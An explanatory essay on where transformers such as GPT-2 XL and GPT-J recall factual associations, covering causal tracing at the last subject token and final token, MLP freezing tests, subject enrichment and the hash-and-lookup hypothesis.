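# Token position in locating facts inside transformers: the subject's last token and the final token

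## What does it mean to say that a fact is located at a token?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", even a model that's small by today's standards puts most of its probability on "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, but the model learned the association in training and stores it, in some form, in its weights. These are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, want to know which weights hold such a fact and how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

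The influential paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) argued that GPT models recall a fact like this one in their middle layers, while processing the last fragment of the subject's name. Shortening this to "the fact is located at the last subject token" runs several claims together. Taken most literally, the short form means that the fact is stored at the token, which cannot be true of a transformer, the type of network to which GPT models belong. The reason lies in how a transformer processes a prompt.

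### The prompt as a grid of states

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and GPT-J, two openly available models that much of this research uses). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this same sentence as an example, with nine tokens: The / Space / Need / le / is / in / the / city / of. "Needle" is split in two, so the last subject token is "le", a fragment with no meaning of its own. The tokens from "is" to "of" express the relation. The final token, "of", is part of the relation, but the model also predicts the next token from its state there, so some papers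 call it the last relation token and others call it the prediction position.

The model's hidden states for this prompt can be laid out in a grid, with nine rows for the tokens from top to bottom and one column for each layer from left to right. GPT-J has 28 layers, so its grid has 252 squares; GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers and 432 squares. Each square holds a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that represents one token after one layer. The starting vectors, which the model looks up in a table of tokens, sit to the left of the first column. The model reads its prediction only from the bottom-right square, where the row for "of" meets the last layer. In the example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" there is 0.923.

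Within a row, each state comes from the one to its left by addition:

h(i,l) = h(i,l−1) + a(i,l) + m(i,l)

Here h(i,l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a(i,l) is the output of that layer's attention sublayer for the token, and m(i,l) is the output of its MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple two-step network). Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and point out that whatever one layer adds persists until a later layer cancels it. This matters for locating facts because if layer 10 adds something about Seattle to the state of "le", the states after layers 11, 12 and 20 will probably contain it too, although none of those layers had to retrieve anything.

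Attention combines rows. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head scores the match between the state of i and the state of each token it may draw on, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to sum linearly transformed copies of those states and adds the result to the row of i. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token's stream to another's.

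The MLP combines nothing across rows. It takes the vector x of a single token, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out a way to read this as a memory. The output is a sum over the MLP's neurons:

m = g(x·k₁)v₁ + g(x·k₂)v₂ + …

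Each key k comes from the first matrix and detects a pattern in x. Each value v comes from the second matrix, and the MLP adds it in proportion to how strongly x matches the key. In the simplest case, one key would match the Space Needle and its value would push the state towards Seattle. Real models spread such an association over many neurons, but the same principle applies.

In a standard transformer, only attention carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026) notes the main exception, hybrid models with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions. GPT-2 or GPT-J can therefore output "Seattle" at "of" only if attention brings information about the Space Needle into the bottom row, either directly from the subject or through the tokens in between.

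### Weights have a layer but no token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, specifies that the MLP is applied "to each position separately and identically". Its matrices differ between layers but are the same at every token. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, this means that if the inputs at two positions are equal, the outputs are equal too. The matrices inside attention also differ between layers but not between tokens. In the update rule above, h, a and m are indexed by token and layer, while the weight matrices that produce them are indexed only by layer.

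So the MLP of layer 17, say, runs nine times on the Space Needle prompt, once per row, with the same numbers each time. A fact that sits in that MLP has an address of the form "layer 17, MLP, second matrix". It has no token in its address, because there is no separate copy of the matrix for "le". What changes from row to row is the input. A key that matches the Space Needle will respond strongly at "le" and hardly at all at "city". A token position therefore says where in the prompt the model uses the stored association. Put six words in front of the sentence and "le" moves six or more rows down, while the weights that process it stay what they were. (GPT-2 does have one table of weights with an entry per position, but this only adds a vector that marks where in the sequence a token stands.)

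Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, makes the same distinction in philosophical terms. An association in the weights is a standing disposition, which exists whether or not it is relevant to the current prompt, whereas a feature in a hidden state is occurrent, meaning that it is present during a particular run. In Beckmann's idealized example, "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head copies the information "Michael" into the row of "Jordan". MLPs in that row combine the two names into one person, and the second matrix of an MLP then adds associated facts, including that he plays basketball. Another attention head copies this fact to the last row, where the model needs it for its prediction. The fact was stored in the matrix throughout, but it was present in the row of "Jordan" only after the MLP had run there.

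An experiment in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between storing a fact and using it. The researchers trained models further on invented facts, such as which two actors appear together in a made-up film, so that the new weights held these facts. They then ran prompts with the new weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others, whereas an ordinary transformer uses the same weights at every position. When they used the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the final token, the model recovered nearly all of its ability to complete the facts. When they used them everywhere except those two places, accuracy fell almost to zero. In some cases, using the new weights at just one of the two places was enough. Since the same weights could be effective at either place, the token position describes where the model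 uses the fact rather than where the fact is stored.

Rewording a question also leaves the weights, and the fact stored in them, unchanged, but it can change the layer at which a method locates that fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that a standard tracing method placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the phrasing. Perhaps the model draws on different weights for different phrasings, or perhaps the method is too coarse to single out a layer.

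### What the last subject token can depend on

In GPT-style models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When an attention head computes its scores for a token, it sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Vaswani and colleagues included this rule, now usually called the causal mask, so that a model could not use the words it is supposed to predict. As a result, what the model computes at a token cannot depend on any later token.

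In the running example, every state in the row of "le", from the first layer to the last, therefore depends only on "The Space Needle". If the rest of the prompt were replaced with "opened in the year", the first four rows would stay exactly the same. So what the MLPs recall at "le" can't depend on which attribute the prompt asks for. If the model retrieves the location there, it presumably retrieves other facts about the building in the same way. The model has to select one attribute at "is" or later, where a state can combine information about the subject and the relation, and only the row of "of" has access to all nine tokens.

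The mask is also a reason to expect the subject's *last* token to be special. At "Space", the model cannot distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that, of the positions in the name, only the last can attend to the whole name.

This argument depends on word order. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", the relation comes before the subject, so the state at "le" can reflect it. Many natural phrasings give only a hint of the relation before the subject, as "You can find" hints at a location in "You can find the Space Needle in the city of". Even irrelevant words before the subject change the state somewhat, so when Meng and colleagues needed one vector to represent a subject, they averaged over short random texts that each ended in the subject's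 name.

### Four claims that "located" can make

With the grid in view, the phrase "the fact is located here" can mean at least four things.

Saying that a fact is located somewhere in a model can mean that certain weights hold it. This claim is true or false even when the model is not running. The location is a layer and a component.

It can also mean that a hidden state carries the fact, which is a claim about one square of the grid during one run. A common test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the state. Probes tend to find more than the model uses. In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy from a model whose task never required it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers separate the information a state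 represents from the information later computation uses, and link the two by removing or changing the information and observing the effect downstream. Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, is a stronger test of use than a probe. It damages the subject, restores one undamaged state, and measures how far the right answer recovers, so the model's later layers have to use that state for the answer to recover.

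Still, recovery shows that a state is sufficient, given the rest of the run, but not that it is necessary for the answer. To test necessity, one damages the state in an otherwise healthy run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small circuit for the words "Nobel Peace". Restoring the output of a single neuron brings the behaviour back, so a restoration test finds only that neuron. Damaging the parts one at a time shows that an earlier attention head and the embeddings of the two words are also necessary. Damage tests can also miss states that restoration finds. If two states each carry enough to produce "Seattle", restoring either will work, but damaging only one will have little effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says more generally that a successful restoration does not establish that a site is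 necessary or that it is the only one.

Both tests are limited because replacing a state replaces everything that has accumulated in it, as Nief and colleagues describe. If the state at "le" after layer 20 matters, layer 20 may have retrieved the fact, or the state may still contain what layer 8 added. The second possibility is ordinary under the additive update rule, and it is the main reason that showing a state matters is not enough to show that the weights at that layer store the fact.

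Finally, "located here" can mean that a change at this place alters the answer. But if someone modifies an MLP and the model then completes the prompt with "Paris", the modification may have overridden the old association without changing it. Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed at layers other than the ones that tracing identifies, and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a case in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the whole model. Moreover, an edit to a weight matrix "at a token" applies at every position of every later prompt, because all positions share the matrix. The token matters only for choosing the input vector to which the edited matrix should respond.

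### The hypothesis of Meng and colleagues

Meng and colleagues stated their proposal more carefully than the slogan does. They proposed that the model recalls a fact in the MLPs, at a range of middle layers, and "specifically at the processing of the subject's last token". The MLPs and layers specify which weights are involved, while "processing" refers to when the model uses them. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with the model using the same weights at every position.

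They also propose a mechanism in which each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs add up across layers at the last subject token, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the final token. They conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well, partly because an earlier study found that a transformer tolerates changes in the order of its layers. Hase and colleagues doubt this conjecture, citing other work in which arbitrary layer swaps did great damage. If the conjecture is right, a fact may be stored in any of the middle layers, and a search for the one layer that stores the Space Needle's location could fail even if the rest of the hypothesis is true.

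The hypothesis came from experiments that restored hidden states, so the evidence is most directly about which states carry enough information to bring the answer back. Storage in the weights is a further inference, which Meng and colleagues went on to test by changing the weights.

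## What does causal tracing show at the subject and at the final token?

Meng and colleagues used a restoration test called causal tracing to find which hidden states matter for a factual prompt. Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Other researchers had already used mediation analysis to find a few attention heads behind gender bias in language models.

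### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

Their worked example is a slightly shorter prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL splits into seven tokens: The / Space / Need / le / is / in / downtown. The last subject token is again "le", and the final token is now "downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual while the researchers save every hidden state and the output of every attention and MLP sublayer. Arora (2023) repeated this trace in a Stanford notebook, *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, and found that GPT-2 XL gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. The next most likely token, the first part of "Bellevue", gets 0.3%.

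In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens before the first layer processes them. They draw the noise for each number in these vectors independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, or about 0.135 for GPT-2 XL, so little of the original name survives. They add no noise to the words "is in downtown".

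In Arora's corrupted run, the probability of "Seattle" fell to 2.6%. The other top tokens were "Los", "San", "Toronto", "Chicago" and "Houston", and none exceeded 3.3%. The noise is meant to remove the subject and leave the relation in place, so the model could still use "downtown" to predict a city but no longer had information about the particular building.

The restored run (in full, "corrupted-with-restoration") starts from the same noisy vectors. At one chosen token and one chosen layer, the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run. Then they let the model carry on without further interference. If p is the probability of the right object in each run, the two quantities of interest are:

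TE = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

IE(i,l) = p(restored at token i, layer l) − p(corrupted)

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that probability is recovered by restoring one state. For the Space Needle prompt in Arora's notebook, the total effect is 95 percentage points. A full map of the prompt takes one restored run for each token at each layer, or 336 runs for seven tokens and 48 layers.

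Suppose we restore the clean state at "le" after layer 15. The states at "The", "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, and so is whatever "is", "in" and "downtown" have already taken from the subject through attention in the layers up to 15. The model can recover the right answer only if attention in some later layer carries the clean information from "le" to the final token. A high indirect effect therefore requires both that the restored state contain useful information and that later layers use it. When the effect at "le" fades in the upper layers, it may well be that the information is still there but no later attention head moves it to the final token.

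Some causal tracing results at the final token follow from the setup alone. The final token's embedding has no noise to undo, so restoring it changes nothing. After the last layer, the state at the final token determines the prediction, so restoring it fully recovers the clean probability. The indirect effect must therefore rise from zero to the total effect somewhere between these two points. This is why Meng and colleagues called strong effects at the final token, their "late site", unsurprising, and presented the "early site" at the last subject token as the discovery. A trace can still show where the effect rises at the late site and which sublayers are responsible.

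*Recall and regurgitation in GPT2* traces a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and finds the same two regions. Adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" cut the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Restoring clean activations helped most at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers 10 to 20, and at the final token of the prompt, from about layer 30 onwards.

### Averages over 1,000 known facts

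The main evidence is an average over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a collection of about 22,000 facts that they had built for their editing tests. They let the model continue each sentence, always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. The prompt for tracing was all the text before the object, including any words the model had added. They repeated each corrupted run with ten different draws of noise.

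"Known" is a fairly weak condition here. The correct object was the model's first choice in every prompt, but its probability in the clean run averaged only 27.0%, compared with 97.6% in the Space Needle example. In the corrupted run it averaged 8.47%. The paper gives the difference, called the average total effect, as 18.6 points.

Because these are averages of raw probabilities, the average map mostly reflects the facts the model predicted most confidently. A prompt on which the model starts at 97% can contribute an effect of up to 97 points, while one on which it starts at 10% can contribute at most 10.

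The table shows what Meng and colleagues found when they restored different activations. Layers are numbered from 0 to 47. Values marked "about" are sums or differences of the published averages.

| What is restored | Where | Average probability of the right answer | Rise over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 8.47% | |
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | about 17.2% | 8.7 points |
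| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token, best window | about 10.1% | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token, centred on layer 32 | 16.5% | about 8.0 points |
| Everything (clean run) | | 27.0% | 18.6 points |

Restoring one vector at the last subject token brings back nearly half of what the noise destroyed, even though the other subject tokens stay corrupted. That is a large effect for a single square of the grid, but it can't be added to the effects in the other rows as if they were shares of a whole. The state at the last subject token and the attention outputs at the final token probably lie on the same route, one upstream of the other, so restoring either one repairs much of the same damage. The indirect effects of enough squares along this route would add up to far more than the total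 effect.

Meng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for restoring the hidden state at the last subject token. In the main text, the largest average indirect effect there is 8.7 points, at layer 15, which added to the corrupted average of 8.47% gives about 17.2%. The appendix says that restoring the state around layer 15 raises the score to 15.0% on average, a rise of only 6.5 points. It also gives 15.0% for the MLP outputs, which roughly matches their indirect effect of 6.6 points. An earlier version of the appendix already had 15.0% in both places, next to a different noise setting (0.1), so the hidden-state figure may be a leftover or a copying slip, though this is a guess. The early site remains under either figure, but the discrepancy matters a little because at 15.0% a window of MLP outputs would do as well as the entire hidden state, whereas at 17.2% the hidden state has a clear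 lead.

The appendix also has higher numbers, which come from picking the best layer separately for each prompt. Restoring a single state at the last subject token then raises the probability of the right answer to 19.5% on average. This is higher than the result at any fixed layer, partly because the best layer differs from fact to fact and partly because taking the maximum of 48 noisy values inflates the average.

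Meng and colleagues compared their maps with integrated gradients, an older method that scores each state by how sensitive the prediction is to changes in it. On the same prompts, the gradient maps were scattered, with no concentration at the last subject token or in the middle MLPs. The researchers took this as a point in favour of causal tracing, but it also shows that the two-site picture comes from one type of experiment. A gradient measures the response to many small changes, while restoring a state is one large change, so there is no strong reason to expect the two methods to agree.

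### MLP and attention outputs, ten layers at a time

A hidden state is a running sum, so a strong effect at layer 15 doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs supplied the useful part. To separate them, the researchers restored only the outputs of one kind of sublayer and let the rest of the corrupted run proceed as usual.

Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers, so they then restored ten adjacent layers at once. The window for layer l runs from l − 4 to l + 5, cut short at the edges of the network. The MLP peak "at layer 17" therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, and the attention peak at layer 32 comes from restoring layers 28 to 37.

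The windows are too wide for the peak to identify a single layer. The window with the largest effect covers layers 13 to 22, and the windows on either side each share nine of those ten layers. Even if only two or three MLPs produced the whole effect, the curve would still have a broad peak. The hidden-state results aren't smoothed this way because the researchers restored one vector at a time, but each vector includes everything that earlier layers had added. So when a figure shows a purple map for hidden states next to a green one for MLPs, a "layer" on the horizontal axis refers to one restored vector in the purple map and a window of ten MLPs in the green one.

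The contrast between MLPs and attention at the last subject token is more informative, because the windows are the same size. Restoring ten clean MLP outputs raises the probability of the right answer by 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring ten clean attention outputs raises it by at most 1.6. The MLP effect can be larger on individual prompts, where Meng and colleagues typically found some window of MLP outputs that nearly undid the damage. With the best MLP window for each prompt, the probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean run. With the best attention window, it averaged 19.4%. Both best-window averages are biased upward because each window was chosen as the maximum over all tokens and layers.

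Attention is still necessary at "le" despite the figure of 1.6, because only attention can bring in the rest of the name. The trace measures whether clean attention outputs in ten layers are enough alone when the position's starting vector is full of noise, and they mostly are not. Clean MLP outputs have a much larger effect, presumably because they already contain what the MLPs computed from the complete name in the clean run.

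At the final token, attention matters more. Restoring the attention outputs around layer 32 gives that position roughly what the heads would have copied there if the subject had been intact, and the probability of the right answer rises to 16.5%. Meng and colleagues propose that MLPs retrieve the fact first and attention then copies it. The layer numbers fit this order, since the MLP window ends at layer 22 and the attention window starts at layer 28. But the averages come from separate restorations, so they don't establish that attention at layer 32 delivers what the MLPs produced at layer 17. Researchers later tested this by blocking attention between the two positions.

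### Freezing the MLPs at the subject token

Meng and colleagues ran another experiment on the early site, which is probably their best evidence that the MLPs do something there. In the ordinary trace, restoring an early state at "le" also changes everything the later layers compute from it. They tested how much of the restoration's benefit depends on the later MLPs.

The test builds on the ordinary restored run:

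1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every MLP at the subject token under study.
2. Start the corrupted run again and restore the clean hidden state of that token at layer l.
3. In all later layers, replace the MLP outputs at that token with the ones saved in step 1, so that the MLPs cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from an ordinary restored run.

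The researchers describe this as severing the MLPs from the path. The update rule from the previous section shows what it changes. If the clean state of token i goes in at layer l, its state at some later layer k is

h(i,k) = h_clean(i,l) + [a(i,l+1) + … + a(i,k)] + [m(i,l+1) + … + m(i,k)]

In an ordinary restored run, the model recomputes the attention terms a and the MLP terms m, starting from the clean state. In the severed run, it recomputes only the attention terms and keeps the MLP terms from the run in which noise made the subject unrecognizable.

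The indirect effect vanished for the lowest layers but hardly changed for higher ones. When the researchers froze attention outputs at the same token instead, they saw no such difference between layers.

The accumulation of states, which made the ordinary trace hard to interpret, explains this result. A clean state at "le" after layer 3 contains the beginnings of the name, but if the model retrieves facts about the Space Needle in its middle MLPs, it has not retrieved any yet. Restoring that state helps because later MLPs can process it. If those MLPs are frozen, they can't turn the clean name into anything that attention could carry to the final token. A clean state after layer 25 already includes the outputs of the middle MLPs, so later attention heads can read them whatever the remaining MLPs do.

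The test identifies a range of layers in which the MLPs turn one kind of content into another. Before this range, the state is useful mainly as an input to MLPs, and after it the state is useful without further MLP processing. Meng and colleagues put the change at roughly layer 18, which is also the layer they chose for their edits. The ordinary trace could only show that something in the state at layer 15 was valuable.

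The design is unbalanced, though. Restoring a state after layer 5 leaves 42 later MLPs frozen at their corrupted outputs, while restoring one after layer 40 leaves only seven. The MLPs produced those outputs in response to noise, so adding dozens of them could overwhelm a clean early state even if the MLPs had no part in recall. The attention version of the test is a partial control, because it has the same imbalance and yet the early effects survived. But attention seems to add less that matters at this token, so freezing it might have done less harm anyway. The result still favours the MLPs, though I think less decisively than the paper's word "essential" suggests.

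The test also doesn't show what the MLPs compute. They might look up that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or they might only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one building, and later steps retrieve its location. Freezing the MLPs would sharply reduce the early effects in either case.

### Prompts on which another token is decisive

Meng and colleagues' appendix shows some of the variation hidden by their average over 1,000 prompts, but many individual traces look like the average. For example, the model processes the acronym "NTFS", the name of a file system, in pieces, and the decisive MLP outputs for its developer, Microsoft, occur at the last letter, as expected if the model has to process the whole name before it can recall anything.

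A very similar sentence about Windows Media Player gives a different map. The decisive MLP activity is at "Windows", the first word of the name, and the information then seems to pass through attention at "Media". The words "Media Player" matter little. This makes sense because "Windows" alone already points to Microsoft, and the causal mask allows the model to recall the company at that word.

"Mitsubishi Electric" works the same way. When the model places the company's headquarters in Tokyo, the trace depends on "Mitsubishi" and not on "Electric". Several companies share the Mitsubishi name and a Tokyo address, so the first word is enough for the answer, even if it doesn't identify the company. For "Madame de Montesson", the token "Madame" mainly determines the predicted place of death. It's doubtful that the model recalls anything about this woman, because a French title makes a French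 place of death likely, and a model with no information about her could have made the same prediction.

The researchers also repeated the freezing test on single prompts. In five typical cases, the early effects at the last subject token disappeared and the later ones remained, as they did on average. For Mitsubishi Electric and Madame de Montesson, the state at the last subject token had little effect, in one instance a negative one, while an earlier token in the name had a strong effect. In another case, the last subject token had a weak effect and no other token in the name had a strong one.

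Another trace has no decisive MLP window anywhere in the subject's name. The model predicts with low confidence that a musician plays the piano, and it appears to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt. The answer happened to be correct, so the prompt passed the test for a known fact, which only checks whether the correct object is the model's top prediction. The prompts that pass therefore include lucky guesses from the wording and good guesses from part of a name, as well as facts the model has memorized about the subject. Meng and colleagues present these exceptions as individual examples and don't count how often they occur among the 1,000 prompts, so the averages combine these cases in unknown proportions.

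## What does the model compute at the last subject token?

The freezing test of Meng and colleagues didn't settle whether the MLPs at the subject look up facts or only identify the entity, and later studies found evidence of both. Attention in the first layers combines the pieces of a name, and early MLPs turn the result into a state containing a lot of information about the entity, before the model has processed the words that specify which fact is needed. How the MLPs do this is still mostly unknown, and it's unclear how much of the recall is complete when information moves from the name to later tokens.

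### Gathering the pieces of a name

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. One part of the athlete's name is usually not enough to determine the sport. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport more than half of its probability. The task is narrow, but its narrowness let the team remove most of the model and check whether the rest still worked.

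The Google DeepMind researchers found that attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the earlier tokens of the name into its last token. For a two-token name, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The two vectors occupy different parts of the space, so the model can distinguish Duncan the first name from Duncan the surname. The sport is hard to read from this sum. From layer 2 onwards, replacing the attention outputs at this token with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly, so the MLPs do the remaining computation.

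To see when the sport appears, they built a classifier from the model's own weights. It combines an attention head in layer 16, which normally carries the sport to the end of the prompt, with the output vectors for the three sports' names. Applied to the state at the end of the name, the classifier was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

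They also ran the model on the athlete's name alone, preceded only by the marker that begins a text. The classifier could still read the sport, with a small loss in accuracy, although nothing in the input mentioned sport or asked a question. Accuracy was still about 85% when they also averaged out attention after layer 1 and stopped at layer 6. So for these athletes, the MLPs identify the person and also retrieve at least one attribute, whether or not the model will need it.

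### The attributes rate

A choice among three sports reveals little about what else the state contains. For a broader measurement, Geva and colleagues took states from middle layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and applied the step that normally converts the last layer's state into next-token probabilities, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL at layer 40 include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J at layer 22 include "NFL" and "quarterback".

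To turn such lists into a number, they collected up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for each subject, kept those in which the name appears verbatim in the text or title, and split them into tokens. After dropping common words and very short fragments, they had a set A(s) of about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2. If T(s,l) is the set of 50 top-ranked tokens for the subject's state after layer l, then

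attributes rate = (number of tokens in both T(s,l) and A(s)) / 50

If 20 of a state's top 50 tokens are candidates, its rate is 40%. The candidates make up a little over 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 tokens drawn at random would have a rate of about 2%.

At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers it is well above the rate at the first subject token, the token just after the subject and the final token of the prompt. Some of the association is already in the token embeddings, since a fragment of a name can be informative by itself. The best single token embedding in a name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. But when Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the name's tokens, the rates were only 4.1% and 11.5%. The layers must add most of the rest, which the researchers call subject enrichment.

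They then tested which sublayers add the attributes. At the last subject token, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Zeroing ten attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. This agrees with the athlete study, where attention made most of its contribution in the first two layers, while the useful MLPs were spread over at least five. The test is rough because later layers never received a state with ten MLP outputs missing during training, so part of the loss may be general damage.

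Individual neurons often add a topic rather than a fact. When GPT-2 processes "Leonard Bernstein", a neuron in layer 4 pushes the state towards "violin", "opera" and "composer", which would suit many musicians. For the English footballer Mark Walters, a neuron in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which come from other sports. Geva and colleagues found these examples by hand and didn't measure how common they are.

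### What a ranking of words can miss

The attributes rate measures whether a state is close to the right subject matter, but not whether it encodes correct facts about the subject. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A token counts as an attribute if the retrieved paragraphs mention it, regardless of how it relates to the subject.

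The model also uses the state at the end of a name to predict the next token. The list for "Iron Man" begins with "3" and "2", presumably from the film's sequels, and "Jr" ranks high for the hockey player Mark Messier. Some of the rise in the upper layers may therefore reflect likely next words, which for a famous subject are often related to it anyway. The top 50 also needn't contain the answer to the prompt. When attention extracted the right answer from the subject, that answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000.

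A ranking can also miss information that is present, because early layers may hold an attribute in a form that the output matrix can't decode. A rising rate could then reflect translation into vocabulary terms rather than retrieval. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is only approximate, especially in early layers, but note that the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. I find this persuasive evidence that enrichment happens, but it doesn't help much to identify the layer where retrieval happens.

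Trained probes avoid some of these problems. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map for each relation from the state at the last subject token to the output vector of the right answer, and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. They repeated this on T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, using three models and only the facts each model answered correctly. At the best layer, the probe ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. This is good evidence that a linear map can extract attributes from the state at the last subject token, but it doesn't show that later layers use them.

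In a toy experiment from the same paper, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts and found that the subject's embedding held all of its attributes added together, while the MLP selected the one that matched the relation. When they froze this MLP and wrote an entirely new set of facts into the embeddings, it still selected many of the right answers. Real names usually span several tokens, so a large model would have to build such a combined vector in its layers before it could select from it. The evidence for this mechanism in pretrained models is only correlational, but it is a reason not to assume that every MLP involved in recall holds facts.

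### Hash and lookup

The athlete study got closest to asking how MLPs turn a name into an attribute. Suppose that the model adds a vector for "Michael" to one for "Jordan", and that a linear function f then scores the sum for basketball. Linearity requires

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so the left side should be high. At least one of the names on the right must then score high too, whether or not that person played basketball. To avoid this, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to a combination of names and not to each name separately.

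A single neuron could do it. If two inputs are 1 when "Michael" and "Jordan" are present and 0 otherwise, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) equals 1 only when both are present, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron could then write everything the model knows about Jordan into the state. The Google DeepMind team called a version of this idea, with several such neurons per athlete, single-step detokenization, and their experiments contradicted it in several ways:

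- On this account the MLPs work in parallel from the raw name, so the connections between them shouldn't matter. Cutting those connections reduced performance, especially the ones from MLP 2 to later MLPs.
- The same neurons should supply every fact about a person. When the team disabled neurons one at a time and checked nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was two facts whose answers are both years.
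- The neurons that feed the sport-reading head should themselves detect the combination of names. In the median case, only about 23% of a neuron's extra response to the combination arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

The team's other proposal, hash and lookup, has an intermediate step in which early MLPs would act somewhat like a hash function, which turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would get nearly orthogonal vectors despite their shared first name. Later MLPs would then map these vectors to attributes. Because the names would already be separated, one neuron could respond to every basketball player without also responding to Michael Duncan. The facts would be stored only in the lookup layers, and hashing would work equally well on names that weren't in the training data.

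Some evidence supports this. The team measured how far each MLP's output departs from the additive equation above, and most outputs went 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking it completely. They also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. A randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, and disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, but it still separated the groups fairly well (83%) after the team removed that signal from its input. It also responds to "External" in "External Links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

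But the strict version of hash and lookup is false. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe for the sport should perform at chance there and then improve suddenly. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Even in layer 1, MLP outputs were larger for known athletes than for made-up pairings of first names and surnames, so the early layers already distinguish the two. The team thinks a partial version may be right, in which early layers mostly separate the names and carry a little information about the sport, but they found it extremely hard to falsify.

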